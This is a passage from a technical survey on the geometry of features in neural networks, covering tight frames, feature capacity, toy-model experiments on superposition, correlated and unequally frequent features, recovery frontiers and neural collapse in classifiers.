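which means that the group is a tight frame for its span with constant λ. Within the group D_i = ‖w_i‖²/λ, so if we plot D_i against squared length, the group's features lie on a straight line with slope 1/λ.

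Conversely, in any collection of tight frames for perpendicular subspaces, each w_i is an eigenvector of S, and the D_i add up to the rank. Ambrus derived the same eigenvector condition for stationary points of the frame potential on unit vectors, so a set of unit vectors has full capacity exactly when it is a stationary point, which need not be a minimum. Full capacity also doesn't require the features to be distinguishable. For example, two copies of an orthonormal basis have D_i = 1/2 for every i, and these add up to the full total d.

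When a set of vectors is far from tight, its D_i values can sum to much less than the dimension of the space. The five umbrella ribs that nearly coincided around a vertical axis each have leverage 3/5 but D_i = 0.245, so their D_i values sum to about 1.23 rather than 3 (my calculation).

### What was known in 2022

Scherlis and colleagues proved much of this theorem, including its structural result, in 2022. They showed that total capacity can't exceed d, called a matrix efficient if it reaches this limit, and proved that every efficient matrix is block-semi-orthogonal. In such a matrix, the features fall into blocks, and features in different blocks do not interfere. In standard usage, a matrix B with more columns than rows is semi-orthogonal if BBᵀ = I, which is also the condition for a Parseval frame. Rescaling a block turns it into a tight frame with another constant and leaves all capacities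 unchanged. Scherlis and colleagues also identified small blocks with the polytopes of the toy models. Ivanov and colleagues, who did not cite this work, restated the structural result through the eigenvalues of S, added bounds for sets that come close to the limit, and measured how close trained networks come.

Full capacity implies tight frames, but not necessarily small ones such as triangles or pentagons. An efficient matrix can consist of a single large block, and in the quadratic network that Scherlis and colleagues solved, it always does. A block's total capacity equals its dimension, which is a whole number, so a network has much less freedom to divide its dimensions among features when the blocks are small than when there is one large block.

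Scherlis and colleagues also argue that the best allocation of capacity uses all d dimensions, provided that giving a feature more capacity never raises the loss and that every permitted allocation can be realised by some matrix. The argument holds in their quadratic network, where the loss from interference depends on the squared overlaps regardless of sign. It may fail in a network with a ReLU readout, because negative overlaps reduce capacity as much as positive ones but raise the loss less.

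The square antiprism illustrates the difference. Let h² be the squared height of its unit vectors, which is 1/3 when the frame is tight. Among all antiprisms, the sum of squared positive overlaps is smallest at h² = 0.308. A negative bias lowers the best h² further, to 0.261 if the bias is just large enough to make the neighbours' outputs zero. The first of these antiprisms has 99.7 per cent of full capacity (D_i = 0.374) and the second has 97.7 per cent (D_i = 0.366; own arithmetic). Both values of D_i are hard to distinguish from the tight frame's 3/8 on a scatter plot. The antiprism that solves the Thomson problem is not tight either, and has 99.8 per cent of full capacity.

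### Close to full capacity

Trained networks come only close to the limit, so the theorem needs a version for approximate equality. Ivanov and colleagues define the slack of a feature as σ_i = 1 − D_i/h_i. The missing capacity is then exactly

d − ΣD_i = Σ_i h_i σ_i.

If the total is 1 per cent short of d, some features may still be far from any eigenspace, but those with a slack of 10 per cent or more can hold at most a tenth of the available dimensions.

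They also bound the slack of a single feature. If w_i has components only in eigenspaces whose eigenvalues lie between λ₋ and λ₊, then

σ_i ≤ ((λ₊ − λ₋)/(λ₊ + λ₋))².

The square in this bound keeps the slack small. If the largest eigenvalue of S is one and a half times the smallest, every feature has a slack of at most 4 per cent, and ΣD_i is at least 96 per cent of d (own arithmetic), however the features are spread over the eigenspaces. ΣD_i can therefore be close to d even when the eigenvalues differ visibly and the features belong to no group.

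### The 3,200 runs

To see how close trained networks come, Ivanov and colleagues trained the same toy model 3,200 times. They kept n at 1,024 and used 32 widths from 16 to 512, 50 levels of sparsity from p = 1 down to p = 0.01, and two random seeds for each combination. All features were equally important and equally sparse.

Ivanov and colleagues report that ΣD_i was approximately d across the whole sweep. At high sparsity it fell slightly below d even though W still had full rank, so the gap came from slack, not unused dimensions. To test for groups directly, they measured the share of each feature's squared length in each eigenspace of S and called a feature localised if one eigenspace held nearly all of it. They also checked whether D_i rose in proportion to ‖w_i‖² with slope 1/λ, as it should within a group. Both tests gave the clearest results for dense features. For very sparse features,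 lengths spread over more eigenspaces and the fit was worse. They attribute this to interference, which is stronger among dense features and pushes them into tighter configurations.

The densest features have a simpler explanation. When p = 1, a ReLU network behaves like a linear one, and a linear network with equally important features can do no better than project onto d dimensions. Since all directions of the input vary equally, any W with orthonormal rows is optimal. Such a W satisfies WWᵀ = I, so it is a Parseval frame, ΣD_i = d exactly, and S has a single eigenspace that contains every feature (own arithmetic). Ordinary dimension reduction therefore produces full capacity and perfect localisation without any polytopes. Elhage and colleagues could not see a separate line of features at D_i = 1 because, in the dense regime, representing individual features lowers the loss no more than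 representing rotated combinations of them.

For sparser features, the total needs a comparison with chance. Random unit directions have D_i of about d/(n+d−1), so together they reach about n/(n+d−1) of full capacity. For n = 1,024 this gives (own arithmetic):

| Dimensions d | Load n/d | Share of full capacity that random directions reach |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 98.6% |
| 64 | 16 | 94.2% |
| 128 | 8 | 89.0% |
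| 256 | 4 | 80.1% |
| 512 | 2 | 66.7% |

A network's random starting weights give about the same values. If a network with 16 dimensions represents all 1,024 features, a total within 2 per cent of d requires no training. At 512 dimensions, a total that close to d would be far above chance.

The load in this comparison should count only features the network has learned, because ignored ones contribute nothing to ΣD_i. In the 2022 experiment the number learned grew with d and did not depend on n, so a narrow network may have ignored most of its 1,024 features. With two learned features per dimension, random directions would give a total of only about two thirds of d at any width, so a total near d would be good evidence of structure. With dozens per dimension, random directions would also come close to d, and the same total would be almost no evidence. One can't interpret the total for a run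 without knowing how many features the network learned in that run.

Localisation is a better test than the total, since the eigenvalues of S for random directions are all different and each feature has components along all d eigenvectors. But the eigenvalues of S for a trained network are never exactly equal either, so the result depends on how close two eigenvalues must be to count as equal. At load 64, the eigenvalues for random directions differ from their mean by an eighth on average, so with a tolerance that wide, many random features would look localised too.

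### Naming the shape

When a network passes these tests and its features do form tight frames, Ivanov and colleagues use association schemes, a tool from algebraic combinatorics, to identify the shape of each frame. An association scheme sorts the pairs of objects in a set into classes so that, for any pair (i, j) in a given class, the number of objects k with (i, k) in a second class and (k, j) in a third depends only on the three classes, not on which pair is chosen.

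Pairs of corners of a pentagon fall into three classes: a corner with itself, neighbours, and corners two steps apart. Write each class as a 5×5 matrix of zeros and ones, with A_0 = I for the first, A_1 for the second and A_2 for the third. A walk of two steps along the edges can return to its starting corner in two ways and reach each corner two steps away in one way, so A_1² = 2A_0 + A_2. The product of any two of these matrices is a linear combination of the three, so their linear combinations form an algebra. The matrices also commute, so they share eigenspaces, called strata. The pentagon has one stratum of dimension 1, containing the vectors whose entries are all equal, and two strata of dimension 2.

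The Gram matrix of the pentagon is

G = A_0 + 0.309·A_1 − 0.809·A_2.

The pentagon's Gram matrix G has eigenvalue 5/2 on one of the two-dimensional strata and 0 on the other two strata (my arithmetic). According to the theorem of Ivanov and colleagues, a group of features is an instance of a scheme if and only if the eigenspaces of its Gram matrix coincide with the strata. The pentagon fails this condition as literally stated, because G has two eigenspaces and the scheme has three strata. But the proof uses a weaker condition, which the pentagon satisfies, that G multiplies every vector in a given stratum by the same number.

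The theorem applies to G, but the earlier steps used only S. For a tight frame of unit vectors, S determines only the number of vectors and dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that eight vectors in three dimensions could form a cube or a square antiprism. The vectors could also form any of the twisted cubes between those two, as an earlier section showed.

The ambiguity is greater when a network contains many copies of one shape. Thirty antipodal pairs along perpendicular lines in 30 dimensions all have eigenvalue 2, so S = 2·I and the features form one group of 60. By the theorem, these 60 vectors are a tight frame for the whole space, but so are many arrangements without any antipodal pairs. This happens at the plateau of 1/2, the widest one in the 2022 experiment. Two triangles in perpendicular planes merge into one group in the same way. Separating the copies requires going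 back to G and linking any two features with nonzero overlap. Elhage and colleagues drew such graphs, and each connected piece is one factor of the tegum product.

Ivanov and colleagues add that d + 1 features forming a tight frame in d dimensions must be a simplex. For vectors of equal length, this holds only up to the sign of each vector. Reversing one vector of the colour triangle leaves S = 3/2·I and all three D_i at 2/3, but changes two of the overlaps from −1/2 to +1/2 (own arithmetic). In a network with a ReLU readout and no bias, the triangle allows a single active feature to be recovered perfectly, but the altered set does not. The formal version of the result excludes this case by also requiring the vectors to sum to zero, which one can check from W but not from S.

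### Whether training preserves the arrangements

Full capacity describes a network at one moment. To explain why the shapes persist, Ivanov and colleagues study training in the limit of very small steps, where W changes at the rate −∂L/∂W for a loss L. In this toy model the same W stores and reads the features, so apart from the bias the loss depends only on G. Let Φ be the matrix of derivatives of L with respect to the entries of G, plus its transpose. The chain rule gives dW/dt = −WΦ, and therefore

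dG/dt = −(GΦ + ΦG).

If Φ commutes with the projections onto the eigenspaces of G, then no part of a feature moves from one eigenspace to another, and only the eigenvalues can change. Symmetry can guarantee that Φ commutes with these projections. With uniform data and equal biases, renumbering the features leaves the loss unchanged, so any renumbering that leaves G unchanged also leaves Φ unchanged. Both matrices therefore lie in the algebra of the same association scheme. If the matrices in that algebra commute, as they do for the pentagon, Φ commutes with the projections.

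Ivanov and colleagues prove that a perfectly symmetric arrangement stays symmetric under exact gradient flow. They state the result for tight frames in general, but their proof uses symmetry, not tightness, so it doesn't cover tight frames without symmetry.

The proof also doesn't establish stability in the usual sense, meaning that a slightly disturbed arrangement returns to its original shape. Ivanov and colleagues offer that only as a hypothesis in their main text. A cube's symmetries, for example, satisfy the conditions of the proof just as the antiprism's do, so an exact cube would keep its eigenspaces. But if the upper square turns by a small angle θ, the overlap between each corner and the one directly below it falls from 1/3 to −1/3 + (2/3)cos θ, and no new positive overlaps appear. The turn therefore reduces the interference from single active features, and nothing pushes the cube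 back. The cube's squared positive overlaps sum to about 30 per cent more than those of the best antiprism (own arithmetic). This explains why trained networks form antiprisms and not cubes, even though the cube has full capacity and the best antiprism has slightly less.

Training may not find the best arrangement either. When Elhage and colleagues used only two hidden dimensions, gradient descent was so unreliable that they had to fit each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss. Unlike the frame potential, the toy model's loss has local minima that are not global, so the arrangement a network reaches can depend on where its training started.

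## Experiments that vary the data, the loss and the architecture

The toy networks in the previous section were trained to minimise squared error on independent features of equal frequency and importance, and they used one matrix W both to store the features and to read them. Real networks meet none of these conditions exactly, so it is important to know how much of the symmetric pattern remains when the conditions change.

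### Features that occur together

Elhage and colleagues trained some of their small networks on correlated features. In some runs, the features came in groups whose members were either all active or all inactive, though their strengths varied independently. In others, only one member of each group could be active at a time. Features that occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, or neighbouring ones if there were too few dimensions for that. Features that could not be active together tended to form antipodal pairs.

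Both tendencies follow from the loss for two features that share one dimension. Suppose each is active with probability p, at a strength spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the bias is zero. The network can give them opposite directions of length 1. It can also give them the same direction with length 1/√2, and both outputs then equal the average of the two strengths. The expected losses are (own arithmetic):

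| The two features | Opposite directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| are never active together | 0 | p/3 |
| are independent | p²/3 | p/3 − p²/4 |
| are always active together | p/3 | p/12 |

For features that always occur together, an antipodal pair gives a loss of p/3, the same as ignoring one of them. Sharing a direction gives a much lower loss, but the network then keeps only the sum of the two strengths. Elhage and colleagues saw some correlated features merge in this way.

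Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that the lost differences accounted for a good deal of the variance in those runs, which is why the merged features became indistinguishable. In text, by contrast, thousands of words share topics, so a fairly small number of word combinations accounts for much of the variance, and a network that keeps only those combinations loses less.

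To see how this works, consider the output for feature i before the bias and the ReLU:

‖w_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) x_j.

The interference on feature i is the sum of the other features' contributions to its reconstruction. In a network without a ReLU, the best Gram matrix G is the orthogonal projection onto the top d principal components of the data, the perpendicular directions in which the data vary most. If feature strengths are measured from their averages and vary only within those d directions, the projection leaves them unchanged, and the interference on feature i is exactly (1 − ‖w_i‖²)x_i. The other features therefore supply the part of x_i missing from feature i's own contribution, ‖w_i‖²x_i. Prieto and colleagues call this interference constructive. They say a feature is in linear superposition if it overlaps with others but a linear decoder can still recover it.

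If twelve features, one for each month, are arranged in a circle in two dimensions, the projection gives each w_i a squared length of 1/6. If the feature strengths also follow a cosine wave around the year, each month's own signal provides one sixth of its output, and the other eleven months provide the rest (own arithmetic).

The constructive solution also has small weights. The squared lengths of the w_i add up to the trace of the projection, which is d. If a network uses the ReLU to remove interference, each learned feature needs a squared length close to 1, so the total is close to n when the network learns all n features. Weight decay, a training penalty on the squared size of the weights, therefore favours the constructive solution, especially when d is much smaller than n.

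As with the densest features in the toy model, the feature directions of this linear solution form a Parseval frame, with S = I. A linear network can therefore still learn a tight frame when the data are correlated. The correlations determine which of the many Parseval frames it learns, and the overlaps in that frame follow the pattern of the correlations instead of being small and even.

Training with weight decay, the setting that most favours constructive interference, makes the frame less tight unless all the retained components have equal variance. If the loss of the linear network includes a penalty λΣ‖w_i‖², the eigenvalue of S for a principal component with variance c falls from 1 to 1 − λ/(2c), or to zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.1, the eigenvalue is 0.95 for a component with variance 1 and 0.5 for one with variance 0.1 (own arithmetic).

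### From twelve months to ten thousand words

Prieto and colleagues first experimented with twelve synthetic features with a cyclic correlation. Each sample has a random position on a circle, and a feature is more likely to be active the closer it lies to that position. A linear network recovered the circle. A network with the ReLU readout also did so at widths below six, but it formed antipodal pairs at widths from six to ten. At width twelve, every feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

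A width of six is exactly enough for twelve features to form antipodal pairs. The data also favour such pairs, because features on opposite sides of the circle are rarely active together. With the default settings that Prieto and colleagues list for their synthetic data, this happens in about 0.5 per cent of samples, compared with 13 per cent if the features were independent. About four of the twelve features are active at once under these settings (own arithmetic). The data are therefore much denser than the sparse inputs that produced polytopes in 2022, and density alone pushes a ReLU network towards the linear solution.

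The main experiment uses text from Wikipedia. Each feature is one of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words. Its strength is 1 if the word appears in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and 0 otherwise. Prieto and colleagues trained the same network as in the toy model, with output ReLU(WᵀWx + b), on 1.6 million such passages.

With 200 dimensions, the directions of related words, such as verbs, proper names or sports terms, formed clusters. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but reappeared when training included weight decay. Prieto and colleagues found them in maps made with UMAP, which flattens a space to two dimensions while keeping neighbouring points together as far as possible. Such maps can show that related words have similar directions, but they distort angles, so they don't show how large the overlaps are.

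The months formed a circle in calendar order, as they do in the correlations of the text. "Christmas" pointed towards the months it occurs with. The presence of "December" in a passage raises the output for "Christmas", but when all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, where R² is the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains.

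The clearest evidence that interference can help comes from rarer words. The network hardly reconstructs "Beatles" when given that word alone. In real passages, its reconstruction explains more than half of the word's variance, and the surrounding words improve the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the passages that contain "Beatles". The same feature also relies on the negative bias and the ReLU, which suppress the false signal when similar words appear without "Beatles".

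Constructive interference is not the main mechanism for most words, though. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if R² was at least 0.5. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition by this standard, and 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder. Neither kind of decoder recovered the remaining 5,400 or so words (own arithmetic). Even the count of 522 may overstate the role of constructive interference, because a word whose direction is nearly perpendicular to the others is also easy to decode linearly, and it meets the definition of linear superposition if it overlaps even slightly with another word.

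The transition also happens at different widths for different words. As the network grew wider, the months became nearly perpendicular while the first ten Roman numerals still kept an ordered arrangement. Prieto and colleagues do not have a complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates, and their analysis covers only networks that use the same W to store and read. However, they did find clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer trained with weight decay to predict which words had already appeared in a text. Clusters and a circle of weekdays also appeared with a second collection of web text.

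Circles can also form without correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, using each pair of numbers only once so that no two numbers were correlated. The network still arranged the numbers in circles, because it uses their sines and cosines to do the addition. Accuracy remained at 94 per cent when the researchers kept only the directions that encode these values, and fell to 3 per cent when they removed only those directions. The points on such a circle are values of a few continuous quantities, so they need not be overlapping features.

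### Unequal frequency and importance

Elhage and colleagues varied the frequency of one feature in a network with five features and two dimensions. The pentagon formed by the feature vectors at first deformed smoothly. When the feature became rare enough, the network stopped representing it, and the other four abruptly formed two antipodal pairs. This change happened at the frequency where the loss curves of the two arrangements crossed.

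In an appendix, Ivanov and colleagues test non-uniform sparsity, with 1,024 features in 256 dimensions and inactivity probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. In its one sentence of text, they report the same linear relation between D_i and ‖w_i‖² as in the main runs, without slopes or measures of fit, and call the sparsity "uniform", apparently by mistake. Their argument that symmetric arrangements persist during training assumes uniform sparsity.

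A linear relation between D_i and ‖w_i‖² would by itself be weak evidence for tight frames here. Suppose the average squared length is 1. At this load of 4, a single tight frame would have D_i = ‖w_i‖²/4 exactly. For random directions, D_i/‖w_i‖² is about 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18 at squared lengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 (own arithmetic), so a scatter plot of D_i against ‖w_i‖² would also look almost like a straight line through the origin. The two cases differ in slope, which is about a fifth lower for random directions.

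These runs hardly test the theorem on vectors of unequal length. In that theorem, the arrangement with the smallest frame potential makes a vector orthogonal to all the others if its squared length exceeds the sum of all the squared lengths divided by d. At load 4, that limit is four times the average squared length. ReLU networks give most learned features a length close to 1, so once they learn more than d features, few if any can exceed the limit. If none does, the theorem allows all of them to form one tight frame.

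Networks can also isolate a feature because it is important, and its vector need not be long. In the quadratic network of Scherlis and colleagues, the best allocation gives each of the most important features a whole dimension, while less important features share dimensions and the rest get none. This resembles the arrangement for vectors of unequal length.

A feature's frequency also has a different effect from a vector's length. In the frame potential, a pair of vectors at a given angle counts in proportion to the product of their squared lengths, so a very short vector can point almost anywhere and add little to the total. In the toy model with very sparse, equally important features of length 1, a positive overlap between features i and j adds to the loss in proportion to p_i + p_j, the sum of their frequencies (own arithmetic). A rare feature close to a common one still adds a lot to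 the loss, because the common feature produces a false signal in the rare one's output whenever the common feature is active.

### Squared error and fourth-power error

Borobia and colleagues varied the loss in a different small network. It receives n numbers, each of which is nonzero with probability 0.01 and then lies between −1 and 1, and it has to output ReLU(x_i) for every i. The network computes

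W_out ReLU(Wx),

with d neurons in the middle and a separate matrix W_out for the readout. Braun and colleagues introduced this task for d = 50 and n = 100. Borobia and colleagues kept n = 2d and trained one group of networks on squared error and another on the fourth power of the error. They compared both with untrained random matrices. They used 20 networks of each kind at the three smaller widths and 10 at the largest.

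Their measure of geometry is R_geom, the least interference that any linear readout of W can have, relative to the interference floor:

| Width d | Squared error | Fourth power | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.56 | 1.0006 | 1.0187 |
| 100 | 24.98 | 1.0003 | 1.0099 |
| 200 | 29.87 | 1.0002 | 1.0049 |
| 400 | 32.31 | 1.0001 | 1.0025 |

R_geom exceeds 1 only if the features have unequal leverage. In an earlier set of runs at d = 50, leverage ranged from 0.009 to 0.994 in networks trained with squared error, but only from 0.480 to 0.519 in those trained with fourth-power error. This suggests that squared error leads a network to represent about half of the features and neglect the rest. Borobia and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.000830, which is consistent with this, since a network that gave 50 features a neuron each and ignored the other 50 would have an error of 0.01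 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 0.000833 (own arithmetic).

If half of the features have leverage 0.98 and the other half 0.02, R_geom is 24.5 (own arithmetic), and most of it comes from the neglected features, whose vectors are short. So a value in the twenties doesn't imply that the learned features are badly arranged among themselves.

A simplified linear version of the network shows why the power in the loss matters. If the output is the projection of x onto d dimensions and only feature i is active, at strength 1, the squared error is 1 − h_i, where h_i is the feature's leverage. Since the leverages add up to d, the errors for all n features add up to n − d, however unevenly the network divides its dimensions among them. When d = n/2, the total squared error is therefore the same whether the network represents half of the features perfectly and ignores the rest or gives every feature a leverage of 1/2.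 With the fourth power, ignoring half of the features gives an average error of 0.5 per feature, whereas an even split gives only about 0.06 (own arithmetic). In the actual task, one neuron can compute ReLU(x_i) exactly for one feature, so squared error probably favours the uneven solution.

The fourth-power networks had a mean squared error of 0.00119, about 43 per cent higher than that of the networks trained to minimise mean squared error.

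Elhage and colleagues also used squared error, and their networks formed polytopes. The results are compatible because the ReLU is in a different place. In the toy model, each feature's output passes through a ReLU after the readout, which removes negative interference, so an antipodal pair of sparse features adds almost no loss. In the networks of Borobia and colleagues, the ReLU acts on the d neurons and the readout that follows is linear, so nothing removes the interference from the outputs. The measures also differ. The polytopes consist of the features a network has learned, and ignored features, which have D_i = 0, are not part of them. R_geom includes every feature and gives the most weight to those with the smallest leverage. A toy network with perfect antipodal pairs and hundreds of nearly ignored features would therefore have a very large R_geom.

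The fourth-power networks have more even leverages than random matrices. At d = 50, their leverages vary by 1.7 per cent of the mean, compared with 9.2 per cent. But evenly distributed leverages don't imply a tight frame, so these results don't show that fourth-power training produces one. Borobia and colleagues say their comparison would also need random tight frames, for which R_geom is exactly 1, because a small advantage over ordinary random matrices could come from better conditioning rather than learned structure.

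### The affine recovery frontier

Average interference is a poor predictor of when a readout will make mistakes, so Borobia and colleagues also calculated how many features can be active before linear detection of a given feature fails. Suppose all strengths are 0 or 1 and at most s features are active. A detector for feature i computes the inner product r·h of the activation vector h with some vector r, which need not be w_i, and classifies the feature as active if the result exceeds a threshold. A perfect detector exists exactly when s is below a number κ_i, called the affine recovery frontier.

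No detector can work if some average of activation vectors with feature i active equals an average of vectors without it. The detector would have to put the same point on both sides of its threshold. One can therefore find κ_i by looking for the cheapest way to imitate w_i with the other directions. Write

w_i = Σ_{j≠i} z_j w_j, with every z_j between −1 and 1.

The positive coefficients describe the features that are present, on average, when feature i is absent. The absolute values of the negative coefficients describe the features that accompany feature i when it is present. Each combination gives two totals, the sum of the positive coefficients and 1 plus the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. κ_i is the smallest value that the larger total can take, and linear programming can find it. If no such combination exists, κ_i is infinite.

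When feature 1 of the pentagon is active and each of the two features farthest from it is active 30.9 per cent of the time, the average activation vector is w_1/2. The average is the same when feature 1 is inactive and each of its two neighbours is active 80.9 per cent of the time. Both cases use 1.618 active features on average, and no such match is possible with fewer, so κ_1 = 1.618 (own arithmetic). A linear detector can therefore recognise a single active feature but not every pair. The exact test for the ReLU readout gave the same limit, so reading the pentagon with directions other than its own would not raise it.

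The lowest frontier among all the features of a network determines its worst case:

| Width d | Squared error | Fourth power | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.000 | 4.49 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.002 | 6.02 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 1.015 | 8.04 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 1.065 | 10.51 | 8.91 |

Neglected features have short vectors, which are easy to imitate, so they lower the frontier of the squared-error networks to about 1. Doubling the load to n = 4d lowered the frontier of the fourth-power networks to 4.31 at d = 100 and 5.62 at d = 200, while that of the squared-error networks stayed near 1. Training on inputs twice as dense did not improve the fourth-power frontier, which fell to 7.65 at d = 200.

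To separate the effect of W from that of the readout, Borobia and colleagues froze a random W and trained only W_out. At d = 200 the frontier was 5.87, compared with 6.27 for an untrained network and 8.06 for a network with both matrices trained. The frontier depends only on W, so training the readout could not have raised it. The first two values differ slightly because the columns were scaled differently.

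With W frozen at random values, the learned readout had 1.92 times the least interference possible for that W, but its loss was 4.5 times lower than that of the least-interference readout. Low interference and good performance on the task therefore conflict for a random W. Training both matrices removed most of this conflict. The interference was then within 2 per cent of its minimum, and the loss was 9.7 times lower than with the least-interference readout.

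The advantage over random matrices shrinks as networks get wider. The fourth-power frontier is 1.42 times the untrained one at d = 50, but only 1.18 times at d = 400. The difference peaks at 1.80 for d = 200 and then falls to 1.60. Across the four widths, the trained frontier grows roughly as d^0.41 and the untrained one as d^0.50.

Part of the explanation is that random matrices already grow about as fast as possible. Borobia and colleagues prove that a feature with leverage h_i of at most 1/2 has

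κ_i ≤ 1 + √((n−1)h_i/(1−h_i)).

At n = 2d the average leverage is 1/2, so at least one feature has leverage of 1/2 or less, and the lowest frontier can't exceed 1 + √(2d−1) (own arithmetic). The lowest frontier therefore can't grow faster than √d in any arrangement, so training can gain at most a constant factor over a random matrix whose frontier grows at that rate. This bound doesn't explain why the trained networks' frontiers grow more slowly. They may be approaching a real limit, or the largest networks may need more training, since every network was trained for the same 50,000 steps. Borobia and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

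### Separate readouts and deeper networks

Borobia and colleagues also minimised the interference directly, without a task, in 16 to 64 dimensions and at loads from 2 to 16. When each feature's own direction served as its readout, all 36 runs reached the interference floor and produced a tight frame to within about 0.2 per cent. When the readout was a separate matrix, the interference averaged 0.06 per cent above the floor, but reaching the floor then requires only even leverage, so the feature directions need not form a tight frame. The link between low average interference and tight frames therefore depends on using the same matrix to store and read the features.

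The runs also had to hold each feature's gain at 1, because otherwise training shrank the readout towards zero. Minimising a smooth version of the largest false signal worked less well and left that signal at about three times the Welch bound. Only an ETF can reach that bound, and ETFs probably don't exist for most of these sizes.

The networks so far have had a single layer of features. Murdock, Cazenavette and Lucey, whose *Reframing Neural Networks* appeared in an earlier section, applied frame theory to whole architectures a year before the toy models. They treated each ReLU layer as one round of thresholding, which looks for a sparse list a with x ≈ Ba. In a network with two layers, the lists a_1 and a_2 should satisfy

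x ≈ B_1a_1 and 0 ≈ −a_1 + B_2a_2.

These can be combined into one equation with a single large matrix, whose columns form a frame. The architecture fixes the zeros and −1s in this matrix. Before the columns are scaled to unit length, the inner product between a first-layer column and a second-layer column is a weight in B_2 with its sign reversed. These inner products can't all be zero unless the second layer does nothing.

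The deep frame potential is the frame potential of this large matrix. Its minimum depends on the network's depth, width and skip connections, which pass a layer's output directly to later layers. Skip connections fill in more of the matrix and leave more freedom to reduce overlaps. Murdock and colleagues predicted that architectures with a lower minimum would generalise better, because low coherence makes sparse representations more stable. The correlation with validation error mentioned earlier fits this prediction. It held across several common image classifiers and datasets, and computing the minimum required no data.

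Follow-up experiments used recurrent networks that repeat the thresholding several times instead of once. These networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones and more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. The results support treating a layer as an approximate search for sparse features.

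## Class averages in trained classifiers

In image classifiers, as in the toy networks, some features are known in advance. Every training image has a label, so one can average the last-layer activations of each class and compare the averages. After long training, these averages often come close to forming a simplex, the best-known case of an ETF outside toy models. But most of these classifiers have more dimensions than classes, so their classes don't have to share dimensions.

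### Neural collapse

The last step of a classifier with n classes is linear. The network turns an image into an activation vector h, computes a score w_i·h + b_i for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. The classifier weight w_i is the readout direction for class i, and b_i is its bias. During training, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. This loss is always positive, so training can keep lowering it after the network classifies every training image correctly.

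Papyan, Han and Donoho studied this late phase in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They trained three standard architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to the thousand object classes of ImageNet. They trained 480 networks in total, counting the different learning rates. Every class had the same number of images, and they used no data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images).

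Papyan, Han and Donoho observed four changes late in the training of classifiers, which they called neural collapse. The activation vectors of each class moved towards their class average, so the variation within classes nearly vanished. Let v_i be the average activation vector of class i minus the average over all n classes. The v_i approached equal lengths and a cosine of −1/(n−1) between every pair, so they nearly formed a simplex. The classifier weights w_i became nearly proportional to the v_i, and the network came to choose the class whose average was nearest to the input's activation vector.

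They also proved that the alignment of the weights with the class averages follows from the rest. With squared error, for example, if the classes have fully collapsed, the best linear readout for class i is proportional to S⁻¹v_i, where S is the frame operator of the v_i on the space they span. A simplex is tight on that space, so S⁻¹ only rescales v_i.

Papyan and colleagues measured how close the lengths were to equal by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. To measure how close the angles were to equal, they used the standard deviation of the cosines and the average of |cosine + 1/(n−1)|. They plotted all three measures over training for both the class averages and the classifier weights. The measures fall towards zero and keep falling after the training error reaches zero.

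How far they fall depends on the data. *Hypernym Bias* (2025), a study of how classifiers learn class hierarchies, found only moderate convergence on ImageNet and described the 2020 curves for that dataset as similar. When the training images included mirrored copies, the network did not reach perfect training accuracy and did not collapse. There was no collapse on validation images either.

### Distinguishing a simplex from chance

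The average cosine can't show that class averages form a simplex. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that subtracting the overall mean determines this average in advance. Since the v_i sum to zero,

0 = ‖Σ_i v_i‖² = Σ_i ‖v_i‖² + Σ_{i≠j} v_i·v_j.

If the lengths are equal, the average cosine is therefore −1/(n−1), however the vectors are arranged. For example, the cosines of a regular pentagon average −1/4, although it isn't a simplex. Abrahao retracts simplex claims from an earlier version of the same paper for this reason. The objection doesn't apply to the measures from 2020, because they measure how much the individual cosines differ from each other or from the target.

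Those measures need a comparison with random directions. Ten random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and subtracting the mean from perpendicular vectors of equal length gives an exact simplex. After centring, the cosines between the ten random directions typically differ from −1/9 by only about 0.04 (own arithmetic). If the last layer is wide, a small deviation at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that training produced the simplex, and the steady fall in the deviation during training is better evidence.

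Neural collapse differs from feature packing because, with n ≤ d classes, the class averages can all be perpendicular before centring, with no interference. The overlap of −1/(n−1) comes from centring and is only about −0.001 for a thousand classes. The centred averages span n − 1 dimensions, so their load in that subspace is n/(n−1), barely above 1. In a wider layer, they are a tight frame only for that subspace. Neural collapse is evidence that training can equalise lengths and angles, but not that it does so when features have to share dimensions.

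### Why the simplex is the best arrangement

Most of the theory treats the last-layer activation vectors as free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce any vectors at all. Researchers call this the unconstrained features model. In its simplest form, each class has one activation vector h_i, and training minimises the average cross-entropy plus weight decay, (λ/2)R, where

R = Σ_i ‖w_i‖² + Σ_i ‖h_i‖².

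The global optimum is a simplex, which can be proved by using convexity twice. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) gives an argument of this kind for unit vectors. By my own calculation, the argument also works with weight decay.

Leave out the biases, and let m_ij = (w_i − w_j)·h_i be the margin by which class i beats class j on its own activation vector. The loss for class i is

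log(1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−m_ij)).

The exponential function is convex, so replacing the margins of class i by their average can't raise this loss. The function log(1 + (n−1)e^(−t)) is also convex in t, so averaging over the classes can't raise it either. If g is the average of all n(n−1) margins, then

average loss ≥ log(1 + (n−1)e^(−g)).

Weight decay limits g. With w̄ for the mean of the classifier weights, adding up the margins gives

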